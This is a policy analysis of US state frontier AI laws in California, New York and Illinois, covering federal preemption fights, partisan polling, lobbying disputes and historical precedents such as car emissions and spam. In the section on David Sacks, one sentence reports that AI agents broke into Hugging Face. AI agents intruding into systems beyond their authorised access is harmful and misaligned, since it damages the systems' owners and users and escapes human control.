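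If the company has not released the model and uses it only in San Francisco, however, it would not have to report to New York, because New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. Illinois's reporting section has no such written limit, though a company could argue that the dormant Commerce Clause imposes one.

### Duplication and true conflict

Most of the burden in this example is duplication. Every three months, a large developer must normally send each state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. That makes twelve filings a year across three states, probably of the same four documents. Each state does, however, let a company arrange another reasonable schedule.

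New York and Illinois also require a large developer to register by filing a disclosure statement, every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. It must renew the statement after any material change, so a company that often raises money from new investors may have to file repeatedly. Both states charge large developers for the cost of running the law, and because few companies qualify, each will pay a sizeable share. California requires neither registration nor these payments.

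A true conflict is more serious, because obeying one law means breaking another. For example, one state might require developers to publish the results of tests on dangerous pathogens while another forbids it because the results could help an attacker. The three frontier laws do not conflict in this way. A report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and an audit under Illinois law breaks no rule in California or New York.

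A federal contract is the most likely source of a true conflict. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, but the New York and Illinois laws have no such exemption. If a contract with the Defense Department barred a developer from discussing an incident, California would excuse the developer from reporting it, but the developer would have to persuade New York and Illinois, or a court, that federal law overrode their reporting rules.

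As an example of conflicting requirements, Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep. Whether these requirements conflict depends on the laws' wording, since a company may be able to check someone's age without storing the evidence. But none of the three frontier laws requires age checks.

A developer can avoid confusion by following the strictest rule everywhere, but this strengthens the complaint that one state is governing the others. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will examine whether a company follows the framework it uses nationwide, and anyone in the country will be able to read the redacted report. California's Attorney General could use an unfavorable report as a lead, even though California's legislature removed audits from its own law.

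### What the bill counts and cost estimates measure

The bill counts that critics cite cover far more than frontier AI. In an analysis published in November 2025, CCIA used data from the National Conference of State Legislatures to count 1,134 bills to regulate AI that state lawmakers had introduced that year and 131 that they had enacted. At most one of those 131 laws was a frontier law, because California was the only state that had one at the time.

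Other state AI laws cover a wide range of subjects. Haykel's survey sorts enacted state laws into five policy areas, and frontier bills belong in only one, transparency and accountability for those who develop or deploy AI. His examples from other areas include an Illinois law against discriminatory hiring software and a New Hampshire law that stops state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public. The New Hampshire law puts little burden on private companies. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) notes that Public Citizen's count of at least 200 laws threatened by the moratorium included rules on autonomous vehicles.

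CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Only $39 billion of this is reduced spending, from federal contractors that become more productive and so cost less. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA reasons that businesses would adopt AI faster without differing state rules, which would raise productivity, economic output and therefore tax receipts. If the government collects about 17 cents in tax from each extra dollar of output, the economy would have to produce roughly $3.3 trillion more over the decade to generate that revenue.

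According to S&P Global (2025), the estimate is for a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules. It therefore does not measure what the country would save by replacing state frontier laws with a federal one, which would have its own compliance costs. Neither part of the total subtracts the cost of any harm the state laws might have prevented.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA has an interest in the result because it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive reports. The result also changes substantially with the assumptions. In another estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the benefit at up to $269 billion over a decade, made up of $65 billion in procurement savings and up to $204 billion in tax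 revenue. The $600 billion estimate has smaller procurement savings but nearly three times as much tax revenue.

Even if the larger figure were right, little of it could come from blocking frontier laws. Most of the gain depends on ordinary businesses adopting AI sooner, and a hospital or bank that buys access to a frontier model has no duties under SB 53. The law could slow adoption only indirectly, by delaying new models or making them more expensive. That effect is unlikely to account for much of the $561 billion, because the law mainly requires documents that the biggest developers were mostly publishing already.

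The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's figures are also poorly suited to the question. Arguing for preemption, the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw cited a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output, and the Chamber used the act to estimate the cost of similar rules nationwide. But the act was about discrimination, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

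### Small firms and federal equivalents

Some state AI laws do harm small firms, but the frontier laws avoid most of that harm. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model usually has no duties under them. A company that trains its own frontier model but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. In all three laws, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers.

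A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might itself count as a frontier developer, as start-ups in Illinois feared, because the compute threshold counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. Even then, it would have only the lighter duties. The exemption could shrink, however. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

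Supporters of the state laws also point out that an equivalent federal rule can substitute for each one. New York's clause resembles California's, except that developers must still send the state copies of their federal incident reports. In Illinois, a suitable federal rule can substitute for any part of the state law that it covers, but only if it also requires comparable audits.

A federal reporting law without audits could therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois. A company that chose to follow the federal rule instead would still be subject to state enforcement, because all three states treat a failure to meet that rule as a violation of state law. The clauses have no effect yet because Congress has not passed such a law.

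Another reply to the patchwork objection also rests on the lack of federal law. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and AI critic Gary Marcus answered Frazier and Thierer's article on the 1,000 AI bills. They called the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork a false one, because the real alternative to state laws was almost no lasting federal law at all. Their argument works well against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws, but less well against a federal bill that contains similar duties.

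### Will the laws stay aligned?

The California, New York and Illinois laws are alike because governors and legislators chose to copy other states, and the next legislature may choose not to. New York took California's definitions but kept a much shorter deadline, which Illinois then adopted. OpenAI has asked California to add new duties on monitoring models during training. If California agrees, its law will differ more from New York's and Illinois's.

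Each law also sets up its own process for revising it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027. New York's AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and from 2028 it must report each year on any changes it thinks the law needs. Illinois's emergency agency starts similar reports in 2029. SB 53 requires California's department to follow federal definitions where they suit the law's purposes, but does not require it to follow other states' definitions.

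The laws could end up differing most on audits. At the event Keith covered, Doug Fiefia said that Utah legislators were considering whether to make audits mandatory, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors. If Utah decided to pick the auditor itself, a developer might need two firms to check nearly the same framework, much as Frazier and Thierer warned in 2025.

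Schruers said lawmakers should first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A common standard would let one audit serve several states, but only if each state agreed to accept it. Illinois's law has no provision for recognising another state's audit.

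## What has the strategy cost in party support, reputation and political capital?

The best-documented harms are public attacks from the Trump administration and subpoenas that burdened very small organisations. There is little evidence that the strategy turned Republican voters against AI regulation. Safety groups may have diverted time and money from federal bills to the states, but nobody appears to have published figures showing this.

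### Has AI safety become a Democratic cause?

Democratic legislatures passed all three frontier laws and Democratic governors signed them, so Republicans can easily describe frontier regulation as a Democratic project, and some do. Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump, who also works for an AI start-up, wrote that the 2025 moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

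Legislators' votes followed party lines less closely. SB 1047 split Democrats in the California Assembly, and SB 315 passed in Illinois with almost no opposition. Some of SB 1047's most prominent opponents were Democrats, including eight California members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto it. Wiener told The New Republic that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other bills (*The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, 2025).

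Polls from 2026 found that majorities in both parties wanted stronger AI regulation, but the majorities were always larger among Democrats. The question closest to frontier bills came from the AI Policy Institute, which asked about a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release (Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked twice whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) asked likely Georgia voters whether the government should do more or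 companies should regulate themselves.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February to 20 March | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News | 15 to 18 May | Protect the public first | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | June | Support a formal review | 76% | 64% |
| Annenberg | 16 June to 19 July | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
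| Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia) | 7 to 15 October | Government should do more | 82% | 61% |

Republican support for regulation rose by five points between Annenberg's two surveys, while Illinois was passing SB 315. Each survey included only about 500 Republicans, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign of the fall one would expect if bills in Democratic states were turning Republicans against regulation. Annenberg's series began in 2026, so it can't show whether Republican support would have been higher if safety groups had stayed out of those states.

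Voters' views on AI regulation seem to depend more on which party controls the White House than on state laws. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats (Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026)). A few state laws could hardly have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

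Voters don't regard state regulation as a Democratic idea. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI, 15% in each party chose the states. Overall, 52% chose the federal government and a third were unsure. The wording matters, because Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a near tie between the states (26%) and Congress (24%) in December 2025, when voters could also choose the industry, the president or no regulation at all.

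Democrats had not won the public's trust on AI either. In an NBC News poll in early 2026, 20% said Republicans handled AI better and 19% said Democrats did, while most of the rest saw no difference or trusted neither (Particle.news' *NBC Poll*). An AP-NORC poll that October also found that few Americans gave either party an advantage (Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

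### The coalition behind the 99 to 1 vote

The Senate's rejection of the moratorium in July 2025 is the strongest evidence that state authority over AI had support on the right. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The Markup also lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.

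The populist right ran its own campaign against the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to phone their senators about what he called an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium too.

Senator Marsha Blackburn almost rescued the moratorium. On Sunday 29 June she and Ted Cruz agreed to the five-year version with its exemptions. Advocacy groups then argued that a loophole in the exemptions would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists (Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025)). Blackburn withdrew from the agreement on Monday night and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether.

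The vote came at about 4:30 the next morning, and its margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post on the fight, quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents after Blackburn's reversal. Republicans held 53 seats, so removing the moratorium required four defections, since three would have produced a 50–50 tie. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, nearly everyone abandoned it, including Cruz. Only Thom Tillis, who was voting against every amendment on principle, voted to keep it.

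Most of these conservatives were not worried about catastrophic risk. Blackburn talked about children and entertainers, and others about states' rights or their belief that social media companies had suppressed conservative speech. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. Marjorie Taylor Greene came closer to the safety groups' argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. The coalition was a gain for the safety groups, but its members had agreed only that states should be free to regulate AI and had not endorsed frontier bills.

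### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. In an August survey, which the researchers described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), Americans who opposed data centres in their communities preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. Opposition still predicted Democratic support after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

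This could make AI regulation a more Democratic cause, but not because of state frontier bills. When the researchers asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Most Republicans in the survey also opposed data centres. So did most Republicans in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), although they still voted largely for Republicans.

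The elections are also weak evidence that voters had come to support the safety groups' agenda. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of respondents in an October poll named AI and data centres as their most important issue, although more than half of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi called them a crucial or major factor. Public concern had grown, with 63% of voters telling Fox News by December 2025 that they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Support for regulation was high throughout 2026, but the rise that Annenberg measured, from 65% to 68%, was within its margin of error.

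### The "doomer" charge

Opponents of SB 1047 attacked the bill's backers as well as its text. They mocked the backers as "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and pointed to their funding from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Dean Ball made the fullest version of the charge in 2024, writing in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder.

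Ball thought these groups had gained influence early because they were "the only ones who showed up" when legislators wanted advice on AI. He argued that Schumer's forums then exposed senators in Washington to other views, while Sacramento had no comparable debate. He also raised a possible conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold services to help companies comply with SB 1047. After Pirate Wires, which published Ball's article, reported on the company, Hendrycks announced that he would divest.

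The funding and the start-up were real, and legislators had good reason to know about both, but Ball inferred too much from them. He suggested that Wiener's AI views came partly from years of working with effective altruists on housing, because Open Philanthropy had funded groups that backed his housing bills. That funding shows they had an ally in common, but it doesn't show that the foundation shaped his views on AI. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center, described the start of the relationship differently, saying the Center created its Action Fund after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for more direct help with policy.

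Ball wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the effective altruist community opposed the bill. That left out the unions and Elon Musk, who supported it. He acknowledged Hinton and Bengio's support but said they were lending credibility to the doomers.

It is hard to find a bill that failed because of this reputation. Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and a year later he signed SB 53, whose sponsors included two safety groups. The Center's Action Fund had sponsored SB 1047 but did not sponsor SB 53, possibly because of the earlier attacks, though neither the fund nor Wiener is known to have given that reason.

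### Sacks and regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He wrote that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written about his fears of increasingly powerful and unpredictable AI.

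Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and aligned his company's position with Vice President JD Vance's. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side.

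Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic responsible for the bills. It sponsored neither SB 1047 nor SB 53, and most state AI bills had nothing to do with frontier models. His charge of regulatory capture also fits SB 53 poorly, because the law exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

Sacks would have had a better case if he had compared Anthropic with its large rivals. Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so complying cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. This advantage doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, because a company can benefit from a rule it believes is needed.

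The hostility is well documented, and it lasted. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after he had left office (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). By then AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made the fears he dismissed harder to call invented. It is less clear how much of the hostility the state strategy caused. Sacks had backed the moratorium months before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic later had a separate dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

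### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy interrupted Calvin's dinner to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, where he now worked, received another. OpenAI issued both in its lawsuit with Musk over the company's nonprofit origins. *TheZvi, in OpenAI #15*, quotes a report that OpenAI wanted documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode and any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also demanded all documents about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI".

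OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

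Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. He wrote that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

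OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, and a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. The demand for SB 53 documents is much harder to justify, because OpenAI could have learned from Encode's funding records whether Musk was behind the campaign for the bill, without seeing how its opponents had lobbied. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

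Encode had only three full-time employees. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports Calvin's estimate that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The group refused to hand over any documents. Johnston said insurers had denied the Midas Project coverage because of news about its subpoena (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). Only Encode's costs can be linked directly to a state bill. The Midas Project and several other recipients had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and might have received subpoenas even if SB 53 had never existed.

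### Money and staff time

Political capital is the goodwill, attention and favours that a group can use to get officials to act. Safety groups used some of it to defend states' power to regulate AI, fighting the moratorium in the summer of 2025 and the attempt to put a freeze in the defence bill that autumn. At a group as small as Encode, working on either campaign left staff less time to draft a federal bill.

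The time advocates spent fighting the moratorium hurt federal legislation only if they could have used it to help a federal bill. In June 2025 Congress had no frontier safety bill close to passing, and a ten-year moratorium would have taken away the groups' main alternative. Defending state authority also gave them reasons to meet senators whose support they would need for a federal law. The argument that they wasted political capital is stronger for 2026, when Congress had more proposals to consider, but critics have not identified a federal bill that failed because its natural supporters were busy in the states.

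In the 2025 post *The $100 Million Tell*, nomadsvagabonds argued that safety funders had put too much into fellowships, technical research and policy papers and too little into state campaigns. The post gives no budgets, so it doesn't settle the question, but it shows that people within the movement disagreed about which work needed more money.

State bills also attracted expensive opposition. The industry super PAC Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started with more than $100 million (IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026)). According to Mehr News' *The Recent American Elections and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $27 million on the primary that RAISE Act author Alex Bores lost.

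### What do the groups owe their allies?

Safety groups have relied on allies whose main concerns differ from theirs. Actors and other union members helped campaign for SB 1047, and child safety groups helped defeat the moratorium. There is no public agreement on what the safety groups must do in return, so any obligation rests on their allies' expectations. Those expectations could still limit what the safety groups can accept from Congress.

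Safety groups and their allies could each accept a deal that protects only their own cause. If the wording of Blackburn's deal with Cruz had satisfied her allies, it would have frozen frontier bills, and safety groups might have lost their most important Republican supporter. In 2026, Tennessee's legislators similarly kept a bill's chatbot rules and dropped its frontier rules. Safety groups could abandon their allies by accepting federal frontier rules in exchange for preempting state laws on chatbots or hiring, but they would then find it harder to ask those allies for help the next time Congress threatened a state frontier law.

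Some potential allies have objected to the groups' priorities. The eight House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 complained that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism", and California did have laws on several of these subjects. But a published safety framework does not help a union that wants to protect truck drivers from automation.

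Helping such allies is also risky. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits, and Republicans voted for them, partly because the bill was narrow. If safety groups joined a campaign to halt data centres or limit automation, they could lose both the companies' and Republicans' support. If they refused, they might disappoint the unions and local campaigners whose issues influenced far more voters in November 2026.

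## What happened when states led on earlier technologies?

Many supporters of state frontier AI laws hope these laws will eventually lead Congress to set a national standard. State laws have done this for earlier technologies, but the national standard was sometimes much weaker than the state law it replaced. Congress set demanding standards for cars and household appliances, but it replaced strict state laws on spam and genetically modified food with looser federal ones. It has passed no general consumer privacy law, although California enacted its own in 2018.

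### Why would an industry ask for regulation?

Companies that oppose regulation sometimes lobby for a federal law. Carmakers and the soft-coal industry faced state pollution laws that were inconsistent and growing stricter, so they sought a uniform federal standard to displace them, as the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian explained in a 1985 article on how environmental law became federal. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) built on their idea and called this strategy "defensive preemption".

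A manufacturer may come to prefer a federal rule as more states adopt their own. Suppose that meeting each state's rule costs the company $10 million a year, and that a federal rule would cost $35 million because it would apply to everything the company sells in the country. While three states or fewer have rules, the company would rather deal with the states. If a fourth state adopts a different rule, the total reaches $40 million and the federal rule becomes cheaper. The company may ask for a federal rule earlier if it expects the fourth state to act.

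However, if the fourth state copies the third state's rule exactly, complying in both may cost little more than complying in one. This is a problem for safety groups that want state laws to push Congress into acting. Legislators kept the California, New York and Illinois laws similar, which answered much of the complaint about a patchwork but also weakened the companies' reason to want a federal law.

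Defensive preemption explains why companies ask Congress for a law, but not why Congress would pass a strict one. Companies would prefer a federal rule that costs them nothing and blocks every state from regulating them. Whether they have to accept a stricter rule depends on who else can stop the bill.

DeShazo and Freeman argued that state laws also lead supporters of regulation to seek action from Congress. Environmentalists found state measures on climate change inadequate, and according to DeShazo and Freeman, both environmentalists and state governments wanted federal standards to spread the cost. When supporters and opponents of regulation want Congress to act at the same time, regulation reaches what the article calls its "sweet spot".

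The article's own example counts against the theory and suggests that both sides may want a federal law without agreeing on one. In 2007, the article explained why federal climate legislation would probably soon include a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. The House passed such a bill in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

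*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* argues instead that older, heavily developed states were already moving towards regulating air pollution, and gained a competitive advantage when Congress imposed minimum standards on less developed states. It attributes the failure of climate legislation to the losses most states would have faced in the short and medium term. On this theory, the number of states that would gain from a federal rule matters more than how much companies dislike state rules.

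### The California effect

A state's rule can also spread without any federal law, through the California effect that safety groups hoped for when they chose Sacramento. The political scientist David Vogel named the effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, after the spread of California's strict car standards. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains how it works. When a large market adopts a strict standard, companies elsewhere redesign their products so that they can keep selling there. These companies may then lobby their own governments to adopt the same standard, because making one product for every market saves them money and the new rule raises costs for rivals that have not yet made the change.

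In the 1980s, Germany pressed the European Community to tighten its car emission limits, partly because German carmakers exported many cars to the United States and so already knew how to meet its stricter limits. The German public was also worried about acid rain.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. But several earlier studies, mostly of European countries, found little or no clear effect of trade on environmental rules. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that followed up Vogel's book, found some movement towards stricter standards and some continued divergence.

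The effect should be strongest when the market is large and making a separate version for it is expensive. Both conditions hold for a frontier developer's safety framework. OpenAI's request that California require precautions it was already taking also resembles the lobbying Vogel described. But if every large developer already follows California's rule nationwide, a matching federal law would change little, and Congress may feel less need to pass one.

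### Cars: two standards instead of fifty

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), describes how the car industry then changed its position twice. Carmakers first opposed California's limits. After the state adopted them, they argued that California was a special case because of its smog and that other states didn't need to copy it. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules.

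Congress authorised federal emission standards in 1965. James Quigley, a senior federal health official, had told senators that if you were a carmaker facing different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, you "would go out of your mind". The law did not yet expressly preempt state rules. By 1967 several states were preparing to follow California, and carmakers told Congress that they needed a single standard because of how they manufactured cars. A House committee agreed that carmakers had to make design decisions far in advance and needed consistent answers from regulators.

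Congress therefore barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. The first proposals covered all 50 states, but California's members of Congress persuaded their colleagues to make an exception. The law required the federal government to waive the ban for any state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. The government could refuse a waiver only on limited grounds, such as finding that California did not need its standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". A federal appeals court later observed that carmakers, who had feared 51 different standards and asked for a single one, had to deal with two.

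Congress kept that arrangement but let other states join it. From 1977 a state with poor air quality could adopt standards identical to California's if manufacturers had at least two years' notice. In 1990 Congress barred states from using this power to force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the California versions. The Stanford University publication *& the West* has counted 18 states and the District of Columbia that follow California, with almost 40 per cent of the national car market between them.

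California also used its power to regulate new problems. Its 2002 Pavley Act required limits on carbon emissions from cars, and the industry sued to stop them. In 2007 the federal government refused California a waiver, after granting it dozens before (Legal Planet, 2017). Two years later the carmakers, which by then needed a federal bailout, agreed not to contest new standards.

California's regulation of vehicle emissions is the most encouraging precedent for safety groups, because the state's rule led to a national one and the state could still go further. But California's power has depended on federal officials, who may be hostile to it. In 2019 the first Trump administration revoked the state's authority over vehicle carbon emissions, arguing that California was in effect setting national policy. Most carmakers supported the decision, but Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo sided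 with California.

Congress then cancelled three California waivers in 2025 using the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets it overturn recent federal rules by simple majorities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian had both said that the law did not cover the waivers because they were not rules. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress four more waiver decisions, the earliest from 2009, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress*.

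California sued, and on 2 September a federal judge in Washington blocked the EPA from sending them (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The ruling is preliminary. California has received more than 50 waivers since the 1960s (Mondaq, *Clearing The Air*), so the arrangement has worked for most of its history. The waiver system still offers less protection than a clause that lets stricter state laws stand, because an administration can withhold or revoke a waiver.

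### Appliances: a negotiated replacement

California also led on the energy efficiency of household appliances and set its first standards for refrigerators in the 1970s. In 1978 Congress told the Energy Department to write national standards, but the Reagan administration decided that most products didn't need any. It also claimed that this decision displaced the states' standards. That would have left manufacturers with no state or federal standards to meet, much as the moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have done for AI developers.

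A federal appeals court rejected the Energy Department's approach in 1985. By then several other states were setting their own standards, and manufacturers could no longer count on Washington to remove state standards. They negotiated a bill with the Natural Resources Defense Council (an environmental group) and other supporters of efficiency standards. President Reagan vetoed it in 1986 but signed a very similar version, the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act, in March 1987.

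The Act wrote numerical standards for about a dozen kinds of product, including refrigerators and water heaters, into the statute. It required the Energy Department to review them on a fixed schedule and barred states from setting different ones unless they could show "unusual and compelling" interests. Environmental groups accepted these limits on state authority in exchange for federal standards that did not depend on an official's decision to create them.

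Keeping those standards up to date proved harder. The Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that the Energy Department had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due for updating standards, some by more than a decade. In the meantime, states ordinarily could not set stricter standards for these products, so although the 1987 deal was strong when Reagan signed it, its later value depended on an agency that was often late.

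### Spam: twelve weeks in 2003

California's Governor Gray Davis signed an anti-spam law on 23 September 2003. It would have banned advertising emails to Californians who had not agreed to receive them or had no existing relationship with the sender. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

California's law never took full effect. On 16 December, twelve weeks after Davis signed it, President George W. Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on the January day when the state law was due to start. The federal law let a business email strangers until they asked it to stop, and did not let ordinary recipients sue. A shoe shop that emailed an honest advertisement to a stranger could have owed that person $1,000 under California's law. The federal law allowed the email if it was identified as an advertisement, gave the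 shop's address and included a working way to opt out.

The Act overrode state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except for rules against false or deceptive messages. One stated reason was that senders would find it difficult to obey different state laws when an email address doesn't show where its owner lives. More than 30 states had laws on spam by then. The Direct Marketing Association, which represented advertisers, had resisted federal legislation for years but began supporting it in 2002.

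Senators had introduced their bill in April 2003, before California passed its law, so the state law did not start the federal effort. It probably did make businesses more anxious to get the federal bill passed before January. The Senate passed its version 97 to 0, less than a month after Davis signed the state law. Voters hated spam, so members of Congress had good reason to vote for a bill with an anti-spam label, even though it allowed much of what California had banned.

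### Food labels: a weak replacement and a strong one

Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on food made with genetically modified (GM) ingredients. Connecticut and Maine had already passed similar laws, which would take effect only if enough other states joined them. About half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. They conclude that the food industry worried more about the spread of such laws, and about what Vermont's rule required, than about one small state remaining an exception.

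The industry first wanted Congress to block state labels and leave disclosure voluntary. The House passed such a bill in 2015, but it did not get enough votes in the Senate. Vermont's law then had a California effect, even though the state has fewer than 700,000 people. As the law's deadline approached, General Mills said that it would label its products nationwide, because labelling them for one state alone would be too expensive.

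Vermont's law took effect on 1 July 2016, and President Obama signed a federal replacement on 29 July. It required disclosure but let companies replace words on the packet with a symbol, or with a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. States could keep their own labelling rules only if they were identical to the federal ones. Companies did not have to comply with the federal law until 2022.

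The weakness of Vermont's case for labeling may help explain why the law that replaced Vermont's was so loose. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a broad expert consensus that GM foods posed no additional risk, and to worries that prominent labels would confuse people. A state law with stronger evidence behind it might have been harder to weaken.

Supporters of nutrition labels had done better with the same industry in 1990. Many states were considering labelling rules by the late 1980s, so food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state leaders feared that federal rules would be weak and enforced from a distance. To address those fears, members of Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The administration then supported the bill.

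### Privacy: many state laws and no federal one

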